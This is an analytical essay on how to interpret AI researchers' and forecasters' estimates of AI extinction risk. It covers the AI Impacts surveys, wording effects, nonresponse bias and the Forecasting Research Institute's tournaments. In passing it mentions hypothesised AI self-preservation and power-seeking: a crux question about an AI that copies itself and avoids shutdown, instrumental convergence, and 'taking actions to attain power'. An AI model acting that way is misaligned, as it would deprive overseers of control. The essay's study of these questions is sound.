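| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 18.3% |

Only 149 people answered this question in 2022, compared with 1,321 in 2023. For 2024, Portfolio also pools the 1,489 answers to all three versions. The pooled mean was 18.2%, with 51% of respondents giving at least 10% and 26% giving at least 25%.

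The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but a small shift in opinion could have caused this. The mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median is likely to be 5% when slightly fewer than half of them give 10% or more, and it jumps to 10% when slightly more than half do. In 2023, the share giving at least 10% was already between 41% and 51%, depending on the version.

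The trend also depends on the question. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean answer to the general extinction question rose slightly, while the mean probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome of high-level machine intelligence fell from 14% to 9%. Over the same period, the date by which respondents expected such machines moved 13 years earlier. The general extinction answers changed little despite this shift, which fits Dafoe and Russell's point that a date does not measure danger.

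### How much the wording changes the answers

The survey's best-known framing effect concerns dates. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. Other respondents estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, even though occupations are made up of tasks and it is hard to see what would keep machines from doing a job if they could do every task. The gap also appeared in all the earlier waves, and in 2024 it was still 56 years (2042 against 2098).

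Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the answers about tasks and occupations differ. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one at a time, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles to automation. They may also have pictured robots when they thought of jobs but not when they thought of tasks.

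A smaller change in how the question was asked also had a large effect. Respondents put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence existing 17 years away when asked for the year, but their answers implied 34 years when they were asked for its probability by fixed years.

If researchers' forecasts about their own field move by decades with the phrasing, their answers about extinction might be unstable as well. The 2023 results allow a partial test:

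| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (future AI advances) | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Control (inability to control AI) | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 100-year | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

The medians are close, all either 5% or 10%, and Grace and colleagues describe the answers as mostly consistent, but the answers are not coherent. Losing control of advanced AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the group asked about loss of control gave a higher median and a higher mean. The means differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The means differed in the same direction in 2022.

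The mean in the last row is also oddly low, at 9.0%, little more than half the mean for the general question. If the danger comes mostly from very powerful AI, assuming that such AI exists should raise the probability of disaster, and "extremely bad" seems at least as broad as extinction or permanent disempowerment. The most likely reason is that respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes and so leave room for the good ones, whereas people answering a single question about extinction think only about extinction.

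The wording of the question can change the mean estimate by about a factor of two. That isn't enough to turn a substantial risk into a negligible one, but the four questions are similar. All of them mention extinction, and none shows the respondent how unlikely other disasters are. In a separate study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the format of the question. AI researchers who are used to numbers may give more consistent estimates, but nobody has shown how much more consistent.

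Some of the 5% answers may not be estimates. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum discussion of the 2023 results, guessed that many people put 5% for "small chance, don't know", and treated the median as an upper bound on what AI researchers really believe. This is plausible, because someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely but doesn't want to call it impossible may never consider 0.1%. It would be less of a problem for the 26% of respondents in 2024 who gave 25% or more, because few people write 25% to mean a very small chance.

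### What else the respondents believe

In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Almost half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and they made up most of the respondents who did so.

When asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI came from misunderstandings of AI research, about 55% of 671 respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A researcher could believe this and still put the risk of extinction at 5%, but it would be strange to present these researchers as endorsing public alarm.

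Respondents had mixed views on the arguments for danger. Some read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system would do exactly what people asked for and not what they wanted. Just over half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, although they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Other respondents estimated how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. The median answer fell below an even chance for only one trait, taking actions to attain power, which a well-known argument for extinction-level danger depends on.

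The probabilities themselves don't show whether respondents had worked through arguments like Russell's, knew of dangers from their own experiments, or were repeating a number from the news.

The survey offers even less support for a particular policy. When asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% of respondents in 2024 chose a faster rate, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% in 2023 to 9% in 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a newer poll favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That poll asked a different sample a different question, so the difference between the results doesn't establish a trend.

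Researchers agree much more about safety research. In 2016, 47% of respondents wanted society to give it higher priority. The figure was 68% in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a separate survey of machine-learning researchers, and 70% and 72% in the AI Impacts waves of 2023 and 2024. These results are good evidence for the modest claim that the risk deserves study, but the questions defined safety research broadly, and someone can support it for reasons unrelated to extinction.

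### Who replied, and who did not

About nine in ten of the researchers invited in 2024 did not reply. One can calculate how much this could matter in the worst case. Let r be the fraction of invited people who replied, and s the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. If none of the people who stayed away would have given 10%, the share among everyone invited is rs. If all of them would have, it is

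rs + (1 − r)

With a response rate of r = 0.1 and a share among respondents of s = 0.5, the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. Using the 15% response rate of 2023 narrows the range only slightly, to between 7.5% and 92.5%. A bigger survey with the same response rate would not narrow it.

This range requires no assumptions about why people reply, which is why it is so wide. Reaching the 5% end would require that every single person who ignored the email has a low estimate. It is more informative to ask how much more willing worried researchers would have to be to reply. Suppose again that half of the respondents gave at least 10%:

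| Reply rate of people who would give at least 10%, relative to everyone else | Their share among all invited |
|---|---|
| Half as high | 67% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Twice as high | 33% |
| Three times as high | 25% |
| Nine times as high | 10% |

Grace's FAQ gives several reasons to doubt that the difference in reply rates is large. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team paid participants, which should have attracted some with little interest in the subject. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. By this survey's numbers, that is roughly 500 people, or about 3% of those who did not take part. The rest never looked at a question, so a question about extinction can't have driven them away. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

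The most useful evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken a 15-minute survey because they were worried about AI, yet their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Only 10.3% of all respondents said the subject had been a particular interest of theirs. If half the sample gave a probability of at least 10%, and that half included all of these enthusiasts, removing them would lower the share from 50% to 44%.

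The team also looked up demographic details for many nonrespondents. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia responded at 84% of the average rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so at least one measurable bias lowers the published numbers. In the journal version, Grace and colleagues conclude that most groups responded at similar rates.

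There is also some evidence that the survey overrepresents concerned researchers. AI Impacts acknowledges that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take it, and that a handful of them wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited. Grace also knows of a few researchers who refused to take part because of their opinions. A very small informal poll suggested that such people might make up about 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts it. If they did, and all of them would have given an answer below 10%, then a sample in which half gave at least 10% would correspond to about 46% of everyone invited giving that answer.

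None of this directly measures what the majority who didn't respond think. A researcher who finds all speculation about the future of AI silly could ignore the email without knowing that it led to a question about extinction, and such researchers may well have lower estimates. One commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* suspected this kind of bias and was sceptical of any survey with a 15% response rate. But for only a tenth of the invited researchers to hold a view that half of respondents hold, worried people would have to reply nine times as often as everyone else, to an invitation that doesn't mention what worries them. The biggest gap in the demographic figures is about 1.5 to 1. Allowing for a ratio of up to two in either direction puts the share of invited researchers who hold the view between about a third and two thirds. That range rests on judgement, but it seems much more believable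 than 5% to 95%.

The exact median is less robust than this. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome of high-level machine intelligence. If those people had been only 1.4 times as likely to reply as the others, the median among everyone invited would be less than 5%. The survey shows that at least a large minority of AI researchers take the danger seriously, but it can't establish whether the median researcher would say 2% or 5%. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) found a median of 2% on a similar but not identical question put to machine-learning researchers.

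The team thinks the 2024 sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those researchers publish less at the six venues than they used to.

### Familiarity with the arguments

Worried researchers' opinions may deserve more weight if those researchers have studied the subject more. Severin Field, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), surveyed 111 AI experts on their familiarity with AI safety concepts and their reactions to arguments about AI safety. Of these experts, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with such concepts.

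Field takes this as a reason to explain the basic concepts better. On this reading, researchers would worry more if they knew more. If so, the median in a survey of all AI researchers understates how worried informed experts would be.

The causation could also run the other way. People who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety than people who find the worry far-fetched. Familiarity with a field tends to go with belief in it, whether or not the field is sound. Immunologists know more about vaccines than most people do and tend to trust them, but the same is true of astrologers and astrology. The correlation alone therefore can't show whether the belief is justified.

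The AI Impacts data fit either reading. According to the preprint, participants who had thought more about AI risks seemed to give higher numbers. But people who had thought very little about the impacts of smarter-than-human machines still had a median of 5%, so lack of study does not by itself make people confident that AI is safe. Bengio's case also counts against ignorance as the whole explanation, since studying Russell's book had not changed his mind. Separating the two readings would require giving the arguments to a random half of a group of researchers unfamiliar with them, then comparing the two halves, preferably some months later. Even then, a rise in concern would show only that the arguments are persuasive, and bad arguments sometimes persuade people too.

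Until then, it is unsafe to discard the unfamiliar researchers' answers, adjust the median upwards, or dismiss the familiar researchers as a self-selected group of believers.

### The spread of answers

Researchers disagree widely, which is not visible in the averages. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalyzed the 1,321 answers to the general question in 2023 and found that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers.

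Sceptics take this spread as a sign that nobody knows the answer, a possibility the economist at Econlib had already seen in the rival lists of 2015. They argue that in a mature science, people with the same evidence should reach similar estimates. If AI researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction differ by as much as 70 points, most of them must be far from what the evidence supports, and being an AI researcher evidently does not qualify a person to give the number.

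Grace and colleagues acknowledge that respondents give very different answers to many questions, which limits how many of them can be close to the truth. They add that averages of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate, which is true if the errors are independent. The standard error of the 2023 mean is about 0.6 points if all 1,321 errors are independent. If the correlation between any two errors is even 0.05, the answers are only as informative as about 20 independent ones, and the standard error grows to about 5 points. The smaller figure describes how precisely the survey measured researchers' opinions, but it is very little guide to how precisely those opinions estimate the risk.

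Sceptics should conclude from the disagreement that researchers don't know how large the risk is. Some people go further and conclude that the risk is small, which doesn't follow. If ten structural engineers gave estimates ranging from 0% to 70% for the chance that a bridge would collapse this year, it would be sensible to doubt their methods, and also to keep off the bridge until someone had found out more. Grace and colleagues say the variance shows that there is no strong evidence, understood by all experts, that catastrophe is either certain or implausible. This refutes any claim that researchers know AI to be either safe or deadly.

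The spread also matters when choosing a single number. The mean, about 16% in 2023, suits someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to have judged the matter correctly. Anyone who suspects that the very high answers are careless, or come from people who misunderstood the question, would do better with the median of 5%. Neither number represents the view of the whole field, and the gap between them is larger than the change from 2023 to 2024.

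### What other samples show

Polls of other groups with some claim to expertise have produced quite different numbers, and much of the difference comes from how people got into each sample.

Fifty-nine attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in work on existential risk and AI safety, gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median is five times the AI researchers' median for the 100-year question in 2023. Anyone who thought the risk was 0.1% would probably have chosen a different career and not attended the summit. The attendees have also spent far more time on the question than the typical conference author, so the problem with Field's correlation applies here in an extreme form.

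*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, their mean estimate on a version of the general question was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers. The paper attributes the difference partly to self-selection. The organisers also changed the wording slightly, had people choose from ranges instead of filling in a blank, and asked the question more than two years after the researchers were surveyed.

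A third kind of sample consists of experts invited to take part in a structured exercise. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which participants answer over several rounds and usually see the group's earlier answers before revising their own. In late 2025, 272 international experts rated 24 risks from AI. Assuming business as usual, they judged that 18 of these each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. These estimates cover a much shorter period than an estimate of 10% for all time, but they also use a much lower threshold for catastrophe, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Hurricane Katrina, which did not threaten human survival, did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005. The 24 risks also include environmental harm and inequality. If the experts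 saw one another's answers, their agreement in the last round is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who answered independently.

Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, 30.4% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible. Only 7.8% called it not at all plausible. But almost half (48.5%) expected AI to have a good long-term effect on humanity, against 29.1% who expected a bad one. This mix of concern and optimism resembles the AI Impacts results. However, the respondents were rating plausibility rather than giving probabilities, and a major risk to humanity does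 not necessarily lead to catastrophe. With 103 respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about ten points.

The format of a question can also make concern look much lower. Portfolio cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in a free-response question. A person can think that extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about fake videos, which are already here. In the 2024 AI Impacts wave, 83% of respondents said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. People can therefore accurately cite the 3% as evidence that researchers are calm about extinction, or the 51% who gave it at least a 10% chance as evidence that they are frightened. The AI Impacts survey is better evidence on the size of the risk because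 it included direct questions about that. Its response rate was also higher than the 4% that AI Impacts reports for the larger survey.

### How the median changes in the retelling

Survey results usually reach the public without their qualifications. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, on the 2023 wave, reported that a survey of leading AI scientists had found a 5% chance that AI would "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The 5% figure covered extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, so it includes outcomes in which people survive. Loss of control came up only in a separate question, where the median answer was 10%. The biggest change is that the article presents a median as the researchers' shared view, although some of them had answered 0% and others 70%.

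A speaker who turns the 2024 median into "AI researchers say there is a 10% chance that AI kills us all" makes the same mistakes with a larger number. It would be accurate to say that in December 2024, about half of the roughly one in ten researchers who replied gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. This version is clumsier, but it would still be an alarming finding about any technology.

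Errors can also make results sound milder. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* presented the Delphi study as one of the less alarming estimates, and reported it as a 10% chance that AI would cause catastrophic harm within five years. The experts had given each of 18 separate risks a probability of more than 10%. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be more than 85%. They surely aren't independent, so the chance would be lower, but 10% is well below anything the experts' answers imply.

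In November 2026 Kauk put the general question from the AI Impacts survey to 241 large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and probably reflect the training data, including published polls of experts. A reader who sees the survey's 10% median in the news and then asks a chatbot for a second opinion may be counting the same researchers twice.

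## The 2022 forecasting tournament and the test of track records

The researchers in the AI Impacts surveys answered within minutes and didn't have to defend their numbers to anyone who disagreed. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, tried a slower method. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together specialists and superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, and offered them money to persuade each other. The plan, as Scott Alexander explains in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), was for the two groups to combine the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and converge on good predictions, but they barely converged on AI.

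### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. The experts included well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and researchers at think tanks who study existential risk in general. The 172 questions covered AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate technology. Some would resolve within two or three years and others not until 2100.

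Participants first made their forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams, commented on each other's reasoning, and revised their numbers over several rounds. Each team summarized its members' main arguments for high and low forecasts. The institute paid bonuses for persuasive explanations, so a participant who knew something important had a reason to share it.

Accuracy is easy to reward on a question that resolves in 2024, but a reward in 2100 would come too late for the participants. For questions beyond 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored better the closer they came. The hope is that people who understand others' views also judge the question well. There is some evidence that this holds for short-range forecasts, but none yet for long-range ones.

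The participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower probabilities of catastrophe, but this may not mean that the lower probabilities are more accurate. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters' answers, and they were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may know each other's habits.

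### The forecasts for AI

The median forecasts for AI by 2100 were:

| Event caused by AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction (or fewer than 5,000 people left) | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate for extinction is about eight times the superforecasters' and not far below the 5% median in the AI Impacts surveys of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reported that the experts were more pessimistic about every kind of risk, with the largest gap on AI and the smallest on nuclear war. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as one caused by AI.

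Even so, when the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. A forecaster can think a risk is small and still think too few people are working on it.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement consider AI risk a priority. A commenter under the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Another reader found that the background material for the AI questions listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5%. Participants who started from those numbers were not giving fully independent opinions.

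### Why months of argument changed so little

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views. If the experts were more worried only because they knew things the superforecasters didn't, the gap should have closed as they shared what they knew. Moving from the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8, and superforecasters ought to notice evidence that strong when experts are paid to explain it.

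They say this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if people look for support for what they already believe, especially on questions so distant that events will never prove them wrong. In support of this explanation, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short range, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long range.

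The first of these findings is weak evidence of bias. Someone who honestly expects AI to become dangerous only once it is much more capable would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second is stronger evidence, because it suggests the believers had been talking mostly to people who agreed with them. But the superforecasters didn't change their minds either, so if the failure to converge is a sign of bias, both sides show it.

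Another possible explanation is that the participants didn't argue very well. In a comment on the institute's announcement, one participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten the question, and that his teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Alexander suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months was too short to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions. The institute ran a second study in response to this criticism.

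### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the scores. On AI, both groups had expected much slower progress than actually happened, and the superforecasters did worse. The table shows the probability each group had given to the result that occurred:

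| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The median superforecaster had expected this in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

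These results favour the experts, but it is hard to say by how much. Each question alone favours them by a ratio of between 2.2 and 3.7. The four questions aren't independent, because the same advances in language models raised all of the scores. The combined ratio is therefore much closer to the ratio for a single question than to the 65 to 1 or so that multiplying the four ratios would give.

The experts' advantage disappeared on other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts did worse. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air was about 60 times the actual figure, while the superforecasters' was 32 times. The experts predicted faster change than the superforecasters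 in both fields, but this made their forecasts more accurate only on AI. Their better record on AI may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to expect fast progress.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters could not beat simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even these medians did not outperform trend extrapolation.

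The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. But the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-term skill may still matter for judging long-term risk, because the groups differed so little in accuracy, on so few questions, that the institute could easily have missed a modest link. For now, though, nobody can use the participants' track records to choose between the 0.38% and 3% estimates.

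### Why faster progress does not settle the risk

It is tempting to argue that the superforecasters underestimated AI, so they must have underestimated the danger too. Dafoe and Russell's distinction between when AI arrives and how dangerous it is applies here too. It amounts to splitting the risk into two factors (leaving aside catastrophes caused by weaker systems):

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe, given powerful AI)

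A gold medal in mathematics is evidence about the first factor but provides little evidence about the second, which depends on whether powerful systems would have harmful goals, whether people could control them, and whether the systems could overcome human resistance.

The institute's survey of participants after the tournament allows a rough check. The superforecasters had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. When told to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, which they had considered unlikely, they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%. The experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. (The later question didn't specify a cause of extinction, so the figures are not perfectly comparable.) Assuming faster progress more than quadrupled the superforecasters' estimate, so their views about progress did affect it. But their estimate was still only a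 sixth of the experts', and the gap grew from about two percentage points to five.

The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress are arguably a reason to raise their estimate somewhat and to trust it less, but they are not a reason to replace it with the experts' estimate.

### The search for events that would change people's minds

The second study tested whether people had disagreed in the tournament because they hadn't talked enough. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 22 people spent eight weeks on AI alone in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the institute expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. It found them partly through staff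 at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Because the institute picked people who disagreed strongly, the study can help explain the disagreement but cannot show how common either view is.

The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group spent a median of 31. Both groups read, wrote on a forum, and met in pairs on video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. At the end they listed the best arguments for both sides, and each side's account of the opposing case closely matched what its opponents had written.

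The two groups still disagreed at the end. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. The groups' initial medians differed more than 300-fold in odds. If either side had held evidence strong enough to explain that gap, eight weeks of reading, forum discussion and calls should have conveyed some of it to the other side, so missing information probably explains little of the disagreement.

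The participants also looked for cruxes, events that would happen or fail to happen by 2030 and would change their estimates. They came up with about 250 ideas, and the institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions. The table gives median answers for four of them:

| Event by 2030 | Chance: sceptics | Chance: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned |
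|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% |

The last row supports the point about capabilities. Neither group expected to learn much about the danger from a mathematical breakthrough, and the sceptics thought such a breakthrough more likely than the concerned group did. Faster economic growth from AI would not have changed the median person's view of the danger in either group.

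The first event was one of the best cruxes. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration, and this one would multiply their estimate by ten. The concerned group would worry less if years passed without it. But on average, learning whether it happened would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

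Part of the reason is arithmetic. Nobody can expect, on average, to change their mind in a particular direction, because today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is:

P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe, given event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe, given no event)

A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% today can give at most a 10% chance to any discovery that would raise the estimate to 1%, because a higher chance would already push today's estimate above 0.1%.

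The second and third rows of the table bear on whether the opinions are independent. One of the best predictors of whether members of a group would change their minds was whether people they respected did. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly reasonable, since a trusted colleague who changes their mind has probably learned something. But a future shift among superforecasters, or among alignment researchers, should therefore count as weaker evidence than if the same number of people had changed their minds independently.

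Much of the remaining disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, of a wider set of bad outcomes that included mass death and very low well-being. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted this agreement as the idea to remember. The sceptics put the date when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future at about 2450, and the concerned group put it at about 2045.

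These forecasts don't show that the two sides nearly agree, because the wider set of outcomes includes many that are not extinction, and a forecast for the year 3000 is even harder to test than one for 2100. But the sceptics were less dismissive of the risk than the 0.12% figure suggests. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to broader views about the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is very hard. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on most continents. Both starting points are plausible, and no event before 2030 is likely to show which is the better guide.

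### The institute's forecasts in 2026

The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports its round of May and June 2026, which asked about catastrophe in much the same terms as the tournament, but separately for worlds with slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The median expert's probabilities that AI would cause the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years were:

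| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. These experts think speed matters a great deal, mainly because fast progress leaves less time to adapt. The institute said in 2026 that the median expert appears to underestimate AI progress. If that is right, the rapid column deserves more weight than the experts would give it. But a system can beat forecasts on benchmarks and still fall well short of the rapid scenario, so the institute's remark doesn't justify simply adopting the rapid column's 10%.

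Even the 10% is lower than the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 with no assumption about speed. One might have expected four years of startling progress to raise the estimate. The most likely explanation is that the two samples contain different people, and that a larger share of the 2022 group was already worried. Treating the two figures as one group's opinion over time would lead to the wrong conclusion that experts had become less worried.

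Superforecasters gave a higher estimate than experts for smaller disasters, the reverse of the usual order. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the median expert gave 62%. Superforecasters evidently consider some AI disasters likely, but they doubt that one would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, or all of it.

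### The objection that the numbers mean nothing

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the use of such forecasts in policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government needs a reason to believe a probability before acting on it, and that such a reason could come from only a few sources. They restated the argument in September 2026.

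An estimate of extinction risk could come from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. An insurer can estimate the chance that a driver will crash because millions of other people have driven cars, but no earlier species has built a machine more intelligent than itself. An estimate could also come from a theory, as when astronomers use the laws of motion to work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, but no theory predicts the behaviour of AI systems and societies in this way. That leaves the judgement of individual forecasters, who have no track record on human extinction. The essay's subtitle describes their forecasts as speculation laundered "through pseudo-quantification".

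More data might not help. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but the estimate would describe today's systems, not the future ones people worry about.

A track record on other kinds of rare events is also hard to build. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a hundred unrelated disasters a probability of 1%, another gives each 0.1%, and none of them happens. The result favours the second forecaster by a ratio of only about 2.5 to 1. Telling the two apart with any confidence would take hundreds of such questions, and even then the record would show skill at judging disasters other than an AI catastrophe.

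The tournament mostly supports this objection. The institute looked for a track record that would carry over to long-term risk and found none. Its researchers also note that most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolved within two years. Two carefully chosen groups studied the same arguments for weeks and finished at 0.12% and 20%, which leaves an official who needs a number with no good way to choose one.

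But governments still have to decide what to do, and doing nothing is also a decision. Suppose a policy would remove a fraction r of the risk at a cost C, and a catastrophe would cause a loss L. The policy is worth having if

p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of catastrophe without it. If a policy would halve the risk and costs a thousandth of what a catastrophe would, it is worth having when p is above 0.2%. A government that turns it down because the probability is unknown is acting as if p were lower than that. Here the dispute between the tournament's groups makes no difference, because 0.38% and 3% both pass. It would matter for a policy that costs ten times as much, which needs a probability above 2%.

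Narayanan and Kapoor answer that governments should choose policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible. That is good advice where such policies exist. But they also argue that restricting AI development would probably make the risk worse. This is a judgement about how likely various unprecedented outcomes are, and it has no more support from a reference class, theory or track record than the forecasts they criticise.

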